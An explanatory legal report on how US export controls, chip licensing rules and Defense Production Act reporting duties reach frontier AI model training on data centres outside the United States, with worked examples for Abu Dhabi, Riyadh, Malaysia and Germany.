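# US export controls and reporting duties as a federal hold on frontier AI training abroad

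## Which US laws can touch a model trained on computers abroad?

US export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technology may leave the United States, and where they may go afterwards. The main rules for commercial and dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to control the high-performance chips used to train large AI models. Data centres in Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia run on the same chips, so the EAR now affect offshore training, which means training an AI model on computers outside the United States, whoever the developer is.

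"Offshore" training can mean a permitted developer choosing to train abroad or a developer from a restricted country using US chips in a third country, and US law treats the two very differently. In the first case, a US developer might rent 50,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in a data centre near Abu Dhabi and train a model on them for three months, with engineers in California sending the code and receiving the finished model as a file. Under export law, a federal official may have a good deal of say over the chips before they arrive, but very little over the training. The answer would be completely different if a Chinese company rented the same chips in Malaysia, because the chip rules depend heavily on where the user has its headquarters.

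In both cases, US law could apply to the chips, the people or company doing the training, or the finished weights, which are the numbers learned in training that allow someone to run the model.

Chip export controls give the US government its firmest hold on training abroad. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), raised the country's standing on 10 July 2026 but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips. It exempts UAE government agencies, the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, and eight US firms with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption holds only if the ultimate consignee and every end user have approval, and for G42 and Core42 it lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts first. So if OpenAI brings chips to its own site under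 the exemption, BIS has no application to review and no licence to attach conditions to. A company off the list, such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would have to apply for a licence, which BIS could refuse.

BIS can also follow up after delivery. Its officials may conduct investigations abroad, require information from people and check shipments on arrival, working within the host country's law as far as possible. BIS keeps an Export Control Officer in the UAE. Such an officer can check that the chips are at the location listed in the paperwork and that the right company has them, but these powers were not designed to determine how large a model is or what it can do.

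US law covers a US company and its American staff abroad only for a short list of activities, which does not include ordinary commercial training. Model weights offer the weakest hold, because a file can cross a border without a customs form. In the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, BIS created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reports that BIS removed the classification in November 2026. Open models were never a likely target, since the EAR does not cover technology and software that a developer has published without restriction.

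### The statute, and what it leaves out

The authority for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018. Akin's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes it as the permanent statutory basis for the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act's core section, *Authority of the President*, contains two separate powers. The President must control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. The President must also control certain activities of US persons "wherever located". A US person is, broadly, a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organised under US law, or anyone in the United States, though the exact wording varies between rules.

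The power over items can bind even a Malaysian data centre operator who has never been to the United States, provided that the chips are under US jurisdiction. The power over people does not depend on chips, but Congress limited it to activities relating to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Training an AI model is not on that list, so an American lab training a general-purpose chatbot in Abu Dhabi would not be caught on this ground, though it could well be if it trained a model for a foreign intelligence service. If the lab works through a subsidiary incorporated in the Emirates, the subsidiary is not a US person, although its American engineers still are.

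BIS may not have used all the authority Congress gave it. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR on jurisdiction, states that it describes how far the agency has exercised its authority and does not define the limits of that authority. For example, the statute covers foreign "military, security, or intelligence services", while the matching passage of the EAR covers only certain military-intelligence end uses and end users. BIS could probably close that gap on its own. A general licence requirement for Americans who train models abroad looks much harder to justify under existing law, and would seem to need either new legislation or a basis in the controls on chips.

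### How the regulations sort items, movements and countries

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". These include anything physically in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is now. Foreign-made goods also qualify if their controlled US content exceeds 25 per cent by value for most destinations, 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned ones, or zero for some sensitive items. The foreign direct product rule adds certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, which is how a chip from a Taiwanese factory comes under US law.

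An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. The training code in the Abu Dhabi example is subject to the EAR because it starts out in California, and sending it to the Gulf is an export. The engineers need a licence to send it only if another part of the regulations requires one for that item, destination, user or use.

US export controls cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country also counts as one. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within a single foreign country, even if the item stays where it is. Chips in a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur can therefore need a new licence because the operator has started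 using them for somebody else. BIS relies on this definition in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence when a data centre begins, after the original export, to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

Controlled items have a five-character classification number. Advanced chips are 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. The servers that hold those chips are 4A090, where the 4 stands for computers. An E in second place stands for technology, so model weights are 4E091. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list are classified as EAR99.

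Destinations get sorted as well, into lettered country groups. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* holds the lists. For advanced chips the position since 19 November 2026 is roughly this:

| Destination | Basis for the grouping | Examples | Licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Close partners with access to broad licence exceptions | Germany, Japan, UK, UAE | No, except for unapproved recipients in the UAE |
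| D:1 | National security concerns | China, Vietnam | Yes |
| D:4 | Missile technology concerns | Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Yes |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia | Yes |
| Five named countries | Risk of diversion | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has US headquarters and the exporter meets reporting conditions |

The licence requirement does not apply to a country in one of the D groups if it is also in A:5 or A:6, another list of favoured countries. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence for these chips wherever it is, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany needs one even though Germany is in A:5. A US developer building in Germany faces no destination-based licence requirement.

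The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects to grant the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless it finds a reason to approve. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption. The October 2023 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) set a presumption of denial for D:5 destinations and Macau and a presumption of approval for most other controlled destinations. BIS can change the review policy without changing which chips need a licence. For example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

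### Measuring a chip

That January 2026 change applies to chips with a total processing performance, or TPP, below 21,000, the H200 among them. TPP is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. Compute Law Blog gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) the chip can perform per second. Bit length is the number of bits in each number it multiplies. The factor of 2 is there because chipmakers conventionally count one multiply-accumulate as two operations.

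The H200 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, well under 21,000. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed, so the older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 despite having much less memory.

Licence applicants also add up the TPP of every chip and put the total on the form, according to a copy of the EAR's licensing instructions at CustomsMobile. The total for the Abu Dhabi cluster is 50,000 × 15,840, or 792 million. Under the remote access rule, a data centre is providing "significant" computing power to D:5 customers above a threshold of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H200s. The Abu Dhabi cluster is some 66 times larger, but the threshold does not apply to it because its user is American.

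### Asking the company instead

If the government wants to learn about training rather than stop a shipment, the Defense Production Act of 1950 is a more natural tool than export law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, it gives the President powers to shape national defence preparedness and to maintain and enhance the domestic industrial base. Title VII lets the President direct assessments of that base, as The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* explains. These assessments need facts that only companies have, so the government can ask companies for them. In September 2024 BIS used this reasoning to propose that US persons report large training runs and computing clusters. Such a duty attaches to the developer, so it could in principle cover a US lab training in Abu Dhabi, but it would do little about a Chinese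 lab in Malaysia.

One weakness of the Act is that all but four of its sections expire unless Congress renews them, and the power to demand information for assessments is not in those four. Congress keeps renewing the Act for short periods, most recently until 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In October 2026, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the Trump administration planned to spend the Act's funds on raising fuel output. That suggests another extension, but it doesn't show whether the information-gathering power was kept intact.

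### Rules that bind before they are finished

Most federal agencies must publish a proposal and collect comments before issuing a binding rule. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from that sequence. BIS often uses an interim final rule, which has legal force from its effective date while the agency takes comments and considers amendments. In 2023 BIS defended the practice by arguing that a six-month delay to its October 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts. That seems right, but the practice also means companies have to comply with text that nobody outside the agency has tested. One commenter complained that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on its own rule.

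The September 2024 reporting plan was a proposed rule, so it bound nobody when it was published. The remote access rule is an interim final rule and is already binding, but its details could still change because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, which an executive order renamed.

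The main dates are these:

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its first controls on advanced chips and supercomputers for China.
- 17 November 2023: A revised rule takes effect, extending the chip controls to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.
- September 2024: BIS proposes that US persons report large training runs and computing clusters.
- 5 December 2024: BIS publishes *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), reaching more foreign-made chipmaking equipment.
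- 15–16 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI diffusion rule and, a day later, new due-diligence procedures for chip foundries.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI diffusion rule.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves some chip licences for China to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issues guidance on licences for Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries, which Quartz (2026) links to chip purchases in Malaysia.
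- 10 July 2026: BIS moves the UAE into Country Group A:5 and approves named recipients for licence-free chips.
- 19 November 2026: The remote access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI diffusion rule.

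## How does US law follow a chip after it leaves the country?

The EAR cover a chip abroad if it is of US origin, contains more than a set share of US content, or falls under the foreign direct product rule. The last ground matters most for offshore training because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips.

### US origin and US content

A US-origin chip remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) no matter how many owners it has had or how many years have passed. If a factory in Arizona makes an accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic) and a broker in Kuala Lumpur sells it third-hand in 2031, the broker's sale is still subject to the EAR. A foreign-made chip passing through the United States between two other countries is also subject to the EAR while it is there.

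The de minimis rule deals with foreign products that contain American parts. BIS gives the calculation:

US content (%) = value of controlled US-origin parts ÷ value of the foreign product × 100

A company must use fair market values without depreciation, so a server maker can't get under the limit by writing down last year's chips. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a part generally counts as "controlled" only if it would need a licence or a licence exception for the product's final destination.

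Whether a foreign-made product exceeds the de minimis limit therefore depends on where it is going. Suppose a Mexican company builds a server worth $400,000 around $300,000 of accelerators from the Arizona factory. If the server is going to Riyadh, the accelerators would need a licence, so they count as controlled US content. They make up 75 per cent of the server's value, far above the 25 per cent limit, so the whole server is subject to the EAR. If it is going to Berlin, the accelerators would need no licence and do not count, so the de minimis rule gives BIS no authority over the server.

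BIS has withdrawn the allowance in some cases. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China come under the EAR if they contain even one listed US-origin chip. The remote access rule does something similar for AI hardware. Morrison Foerster warns that a reseller can't rely on the allowance if it knows that US-origin advanced chips are going to a data centre that will use them in a way the rule prohibits.

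BIS treats a chip made in a Taiwanese factory as foreign-made even if its designer is American, so the chip doesn't count as US-origin content in another company's server. To control it, BIS needs the foreign direct product rule.

### How the foreign direct product rule grew

A "direct product" is the immediate result of using a technology or a piece of software. The general version of the rule covers foreign-made items under national security controls that are going to Country Group D:1 or a few heavily sanctioned countries. In 2020 BIS wrote a much broader version for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Huawei was already on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. The Huawei version makes almost any item subject to the EAR if a factory made it with listed US inputs and Huawei is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user.

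*Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a guide from a compliance training provider, describes BIS reusing that "playbook" in 2022 against Chinese organisations in advanced computing. BIS also announced versions for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine. Three weeks earlier, BIS (2022) had gathered its foreign direct product rules into section 734.9 of the EAR from a general prohibition and a footnote to the Entity List.

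BIS created the version for AI chips, paragraph (h) of that section, in October 2022. It brings a foreign-made item under the EAR only if the item meets both a product test and a destination test.

### Section 734.9(h), clause by clause

The product test starts with how the item was made. One way to meet this part of the test is for the item to be the direct product of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of 27 listed classifications. These cover electronics, computers, telecoms and information security, and they include much of the software used to design chips.

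Alternatively, the item may come from a plant that is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single machine can therefore be enough, even a Japanese one, if it is the direct product of listed US technology.

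The product test also requires the item to be a 3A090 chip, a 4A090 server, technology for either of them, or a ".z" item, which is a chip or computer classified elsewhere on the control list that also meets the performance limits for advanced chips. An AI model is none of these, so training one in Riyadh on US-controlled chips does not make it a US-controlled item under paragraph (h).

The destination test used to limit the reach of US law considerably, but now hardly limits it because every chip that leaves a factory has a destination. The seller must have knowledge that the item is "destined to any location worldwide", or that it will go into a part, component, computer or piece of equipment that is not EAR99 and is bound for anywhere in the world.

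A separate clause in the destination test covers technology that a company develops for producing a chip, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The clause targets the design files that a Chinese chip company sends to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. If the company used listed US software to create those files, they can be subject to the EAR even if they go from Shenzhen to Taiwan without passing through a US server.

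In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Under the worldwide wording, knowledge no longer decides much about jurisdiction, but it still matters a great deal at the licensing stage, for example when BIS has to show that a seller knew who would use a data centre.

BIS can also settle whether one of these rules covers a particular foreign-made item by notifying a company directly that the item is subject to the EAR and requires a licence. An official can give this notice orally, as long as written notice follows within two working days.

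### Why the worldwide wording matters

When it began in October 2022, the destination test covered chips going to China. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS extended the controls to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 because it was worried about Chinese buyers getting chips through third countries. It also tightened the performance limits after learning that some chips just under them were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones.

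In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) created separate versions of the direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. It also put new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS did not change the destinations in paragraph (h) at that time. The AI diffusion rule made that wording worldwide in January 2025 and also required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere.

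In November 2026 BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement but kept the worldwide jurisdiction. Morrison Foerster calls this "a major development", which seems right, although it is easy to miss because the text stayed the same.

Under the 2023 wording, a chip going from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese owner would probably have been outside the EAR, because Malaysia is not in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. BIS can't require a licence for an item outside the EAR, so the new licence requirements for the five named countries would have covered only chips of US origin and missed most of the market. The new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, which applies wherever the data centre is, would have had the same gap.

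With the worldwide wording in place, the chip is subject to the EAR from the day it leaves the factory. BIS can add or drop a country's licence requirement without first establishing authority over the chip. A permitted developer training in Germany may never notice this, because the chips need no licence to go there. But if the developer resells them after three years, it has to check who the buyer is, because the chips are still subject to the EAR.

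### From California to Riyadh, and then resold

Take a chip like the H200, designed in California for a US company, with no Chinese company anywhere in the chain until the end.

1. The designer sends its files from California to a foundry in Taiwan. This is an export of US-origin technology, so the EAR apply before the chip exists.
2. The foundry makes the chip and ships it to a server company in Mexico. The chip is foreign-made, but it is the direct product of listed technology, and the foundry's production line depends on listed US equipment as well. It is a 3A090 item, and it is subject to the EAR. Shipping it to Mexico is a reexport, but Mexico is not in one of the controlled country groups, so the destination doesn't trigger a licence requirement.
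3. The Mexican company builds the chip into a server. This doesn't launder the chip. Paragraph (h) covers chips that go into computers, and the finished server is a 4A090 item, which is on the list of covered products too. The de minimis percentage is beside the point, because the jurisdiction over the chip never came from US content.
4. The Mexican company ships the server to Riyadh. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so somebody needs a licence from BIS, and the responsibility falls on the Mexican company as the reexporter.
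5. Two years later the Saudi operator sells the server. If the buyer is another company in Riyadh, the sale is an in-country transfer, and the operator has to check whether its licence allows it. If the buyer is in Kuala Lumpur, the sale is a reexport to one of the five named countries. If the buyer is the Riyadh subsidiary of a Chinese company, it needs a licence because of where its parent has its headquarters.

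In BIS's view, US law applies to the sale in the last step even if the seller and buyer are both foreign, the contract is under Saudi law, and payment is in riyals. But BIS may never learn of the sale, and a Saudi court may be unwilling to enforce an American regulation.

For a US developer that wants to train in Riyadh, nearly all the difficulty is in getting the server there. Once the server has arrived under a licence, running a training job on it isn't an export of the server. The developer still has to comply with any conditions in the licence, and it can't assume it may transfer the server to someone else.

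### A chip that no American designed

Suppose instead that the designer is a small Singaporean company that sells video-processing chips and uses the same Taiwanese foundry. No American company is involved in the order, but the engineers probably used US design software, and the production line depends on US equipment. If the chip is fast enough to be a 3A090 item, it is subject to the EAR, just as the Californian one is.

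The foundry may not know how fast the chip is. A customer can understate its performance, and the contract may prevent the foundry from analysing the design. Even checking the design file may not be enough. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a customer can order a chip with slightly fewer transistors than the number that would make the foundry suspicious, then pay another company to build it into a package that exceeds the limits.

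In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. It later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still qualify as advanced. So in January 2025 it introduced a presumption for logic chips made on a process of roughly 16 or 14 nanometres or below. If a foundry or chip-packaging company wants to export one, BIS presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. The exporter has to overcome that presumption or treat the chip as a 3A090.a chip.

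The rule is clever because BIS replaced performance, which the foundry can't easily verify, with facts that it can. The foundry knows which process it used, and it and the packager can together count the transistors.

There were three ways to overcome the presumption. The designer could be "approved", meaning a US interagency committee had vetted it and put it on a published list, or "authorised" under criteria in the rule. The foundry could package the chip itself and confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the basic limit. Or a packaging company on another BIS list could confirm the transistor count. At first, designers from Taiwan and a set of partner countries generally qualified as authorised until 13 April 2026. In April, BIS (2026) extended that date.

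The two transistor-counting routes were useful to small designers who had never applied for approval. The BIS list has 24 packaging companies, six of them Korean, including Samsung Electronics, according to the journalist 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

Since 19 November 2026, a designer can't use either counting route if it is in, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five named countries. It can use only the route for approved and authorised designers. Our Singapore company might have no interest in AI but design a chip with 20 billion transistors. In October the foundry could have counted the transistors, recorded the result and shipped the chip without a licence. Now, unless the company is approved or authorised, the foundry must treat the chip as an advanced AI chip and needs a licence to ship it to Singapore.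 A designer in Britain with the same chip can still use the counting routes.

BIS wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in South-East Asia and ordering chips in pieces. 이 reports worry in Korea about lost business for Samsung's foundry and the packagers. The rule will certainly catch some innocent companies, but a shell company would also say that its chips were for video processing, and counting transistors doesn't help much if the buyer plans to combine several chips later.

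### Where the rule stops

Paragraph (h) does not cover a chip if nobody used the listed US technology or software to make it and no essential machine on the production line derives from them. Chinese companies have an obvious reason to build such a line. In January 2025 BIS judged that exceeding the performance limits was "extremely challenging" without US technology, software and tools. That judgement reflected the state of the industry at the time, and it becomes less accurate as Chinese machines replace American ones.

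The paragraph also doesn't apply to chips that fall below the performance limits. A developer could in principle make up the difference by buying more of these chips, but would need more power, networking and engineering time. Other parts of the EAR may apply to these chips, particularly if the buyer is on the Entity List.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the important test of this boundary because they are the main alternative to Nvidia's for a data centre that wants to avoid US control. Huawei designs them in China, and Chinese companies use them to train AI models. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, BIS issued guidance on advanced Chinese chips, naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS at first stated in its announcement that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but soon replaced that sentence with a milder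 warning about the risks of using them.

The legal theory is that Huawei's chips are powerful enough to be 3A090 items and are subject to the EAR because they were probably made with US software or equipment. Sending Huawei's design files to the factory, or the finished chips from the factory to Huawei, required a licence. BIS presumes that there was no such licence, so somebody probably broke the rules before the chips reached a customer.

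That alone would be a problem for Huawei and the factory. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR extends it to the customer by forbidding dealings in an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, including buying, selling, transporting, financing, storing, servicing or using the item. A Malaysian data centre that installs Ascend chips could therefore be breaking US law, even if no American company sold it anything. BIS made an exception for people who obtain the chips only to analyse or test them, and told everyone else to ask the supplier for evidence of a licence first.

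Because this restriction covers "using" the chips, it applies more directly to offshore training than most chip rules do. A US developer that trained a model on Ascend chips in Malaysia would risk penalties for the training itself, whereas on properly licensed Nvidia chips it would not. A Chinese developer using the same data centre would legally face the same risk, but BIS would find it much easier to put pressure on the data centre, its bank or its other chip suppliers than on the developer.

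The theory rests on a presumption about how Huawei's suppliers make the chips, which gets weaker as China's equipment industry improves. It also requires the customer to have "knowledge" of a violation. Publishing the guidance helps BIS prove this, because a data centre that has read it will struggle to claim ignorance. But guidance only interprets the regulations, and a company could argue in a US court that a general suspicion about a whole product line isn't knowledge about the chips in its own racks.

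### The objection from international law

Many governments and lawyers think US control over chips abroad goes too far. Under customary international law, a state can normally make rules for conduct on its territory and for its own nationals. It has narrower grounds for regulating threats to its security and conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. A Taiwanese company's sale to a Saudi one doesn't obviously fit either of the two main grounds. The critics say the chip's US origin doesn't give the US jurisdiction over the sale, because goods don't have a nationality.

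The European Community made that argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. A Dutch court sided with the critics the same year and ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver equipment it had contracted to supply, despite the US embargo. The administration lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

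The United States replies that the rules attach to items and that nobody has to use American technology. A foundry that buys American machines and software accepts American conditions on their use, much as a licensee accepts the terms of a licence. Washington also justifies the rules on security grounds, since it regards advanced AI in Chinese hands as a military threat. A foreign company would have trouble raising the objection in a US court, because the Export Control Reform Act expressly covers foreigners.

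The reply is fairly strong for the Californian chip in Riyadh, because the design is American and everyone in the supply chain knows it. It is weaker for the Singaporean chip, where the link to the US may be a testing machine that the foundry bought years before BIS wrote the rule. It looks weakest for a data centre using Ascend chips, because the data centre accepted no American conditions and the supposed violation happened in a transaction it took no part in.

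BIS makes some exceptions for allies. One of its zero-allowance rules for chipmaking equipment does not apply if the machine is on the export control list of the country that first exported it. Japan added such equipment to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. If the US persuades a government to adopt a similar control, most of the dispute over jurisdiction goes away.

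With other countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies more on pressure. In the remote access rule, it warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the export control system. The foreign companies involved could be added to the Entity List. A data centre that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips would take that threat seriously even if it doubted the rule's basis in international law.

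On 21 May 2025, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the US measures on Ascend chips might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Under the EAR, complying with US export rules does not relieve a company of its obligations under foreign law. A Malaysian operator with customers in both countries could therefore face US penalties for using Ascend chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to use them.

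## When does a data centre abroad need a US licence for its chips, and what can the licence require?

Whether a data centre abroad needs a US licence for its chips depends mainly on which country it is in and where the company receiving the chips has its headquarters. Since 19 November 2026, the licence requirement can differ between an American company and a local one building data centres next door to each other in Malaysia.

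### Destinations

BIS has gone back to its October 2023 position for most of the world. Morrison Foerster describes the remote access rule as restoring the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Besides China and Russia, these groups include several countries that want to host large data centres, such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. The exception for countries that are also in A:5 or A:6 matters most for Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6, so a data centre's location there doesn't alone create a licence requirement.

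The new requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil covers chips moving within these countries as well as into them. A Malaysian operator that sells used servers to another Malaysian operator may therefore need a licence, even if the servers arrived years ago without a licence. BIS gave some shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets the Commerce Secretary add a country to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS doesn't have to take comments first, and a large data centre takes a year or more to build, so a developer could start building in a country where it needs no licence and find that it needs one by the time the chips are ready to ship.

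Everywhere else, the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement. That covers most of the large hosting countries: Canada, Mexico, the UK, Ireland, Germany, France, the Netherlands, the Nordic countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and Australia. The number of chips makes no difference. A US or British developer could put 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips in Norway and train any model on them without applying to BIS for a licence.

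Chinese companies can't use those countries in the same way, because their foreign subsidiaries need a licence too. During the 18 months when BIS was not enforcing the AI diffusion rule, some exporters wondered whether this requirement had also lapsed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that it had not, because it was older than the diffusion rule and the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it.

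Taken together, the destination and headquarters tests give the following results for advanced chips, assuming that nobody involved is on the Entity List and that the data centre isn't renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers:

| Who receives the chips | Germany | Malaysia | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developer | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report | Licence | No licence if BIS has approved it by name |
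| British developer | No licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian operator | No licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Chinese company's subsidiary | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The headquarters test has a gap that the five-country list partly fills. If Chinese founders move their company to Singapore and it has no Chinese parent company, it may no longer count as Chinese under the chip rules. Before November 2026, such a company could probably have bought chips for a data centre in Singapore without a licence. Now it needs one, as does every other Singaporean company. It could still build in Japan, where BIS would have to rely on its other controls.

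### The exclusion for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply to companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, so Microsoft can ship chips to its own data centre in Johor, Malaysia, without a licence. The requirement for the D groups has no similar exclusion, so Microsoft needs a licence to put the same chips in Riyadh.

The exclusion is less useful to the many developers that rent their computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". If a US developer buys the chips and places them in a building owned by a Malaysian company, the developer is probably the end user and the exclusion should apply. If the Malaysian company buys the chips and rents them to the developer, BIS would more likely treat the Malaysian company as the end user, and that company would need a licence even if its only customer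 were American. It is difficult to say how far a remote customer can count as a user of the chips.

The exclusion also depends on reporting to BIS. The company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report, so a server maker in Taiwan would report on a delivery to Microsoft in Johor. BIS refers to "certain reporting requirements" in its summary of the rule but doesn't list them there. For comparison, under its programme for approved data centres, BIS requires reexporters to report who received the items, who handled them on the way, and their quantity, value and classification. From reports like that, BIS would learn how many chips an American company has in Malaysia, but not what it is training.

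Even a basic list of recipients would be useful. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes Johari Abdul Ghani, a Malaysian minister, as saying on 1 December that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers. BIS may soon know more than the Malaysian government about the American data centres in Malaysia, but BIS worries about the locally owned ones, which need licences.

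### Companies owned by listed companies

BIS also restricts exports to organisations named on its Entity List, and in September 2025 it extended those restrictions to companies that listed organisations own. *BIS Expands Impact of U.S. Export Controls with 50 Percent Rule* (Friedman, Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that a foreign company faces the same restrictions as any owner that holds at least 50 per cent of it and is on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or, in some cases, the Treasury's sanctions list. BIS adds listed owners' stakes together, so if one listed company owns 30 per cent of a data centre operator and another owns 25 per cent, the operator is covered, and the stricter of its owners' restrictions applies.

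This affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) links the suspension to trade talks in South Korea between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, after which China suspended its new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. The US suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. The two-month extension looks like part of the same bargaining. The rule will come back into force unless BIS acts again.

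In the meantime the older test applies, which *Not Your Usual Monday* (Maberry, Dombek and colleagues, 2025) calls the "legally distinct" test. Under it, a subsidiary that is not itself on the list doesn't inherit its parent's restrictions, but an exporter still has to watch for signs that the goods will end up with the parent.

For advanced chips, the affiliates rule would add less than one might expect, because a Chinese company's subsidiaries already need a licence everywhere. It would matter more in three situations. First, a data centre in Thailand might be a joint venture owned half by a Chinese company on the Entity List and half by a Thai company, so it could be unclear whether the Chinese company is the "ultimate parent". Second, an owner on the Entity List might have its headquarters outside the D:5 countries. Third, Entity List restrictions usually cover everything subject to the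 EAR, so the joint venture could also have trouble buying American networking equipment and software.

Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) adds that the rule would work together with the foreign direct product rules, so a foreign chip made with US equipment could need a licence because of who owns the buyer. The law firm also notes that no commercial screening tool adds up ownership stakes across the different lists, and that European privacy law or China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid a company from collecting the ownership data. A chip distributor trying to comply could therefore have no lawful way to find out who owns its customer.

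### What BIS can ask for

When a data centre needs a licence, BIS can ask questions before the chips are shipped. The licensing instructions on CustomsMobile, as of August 2026, specifically address purchase orders for AI chips. They also include an older requirement that end users of high-performance computers going to certain countries sign a security plan, which the exporter submits with the application. Officials from the Defense, State and Energy Departments can review applications alongside BIS.

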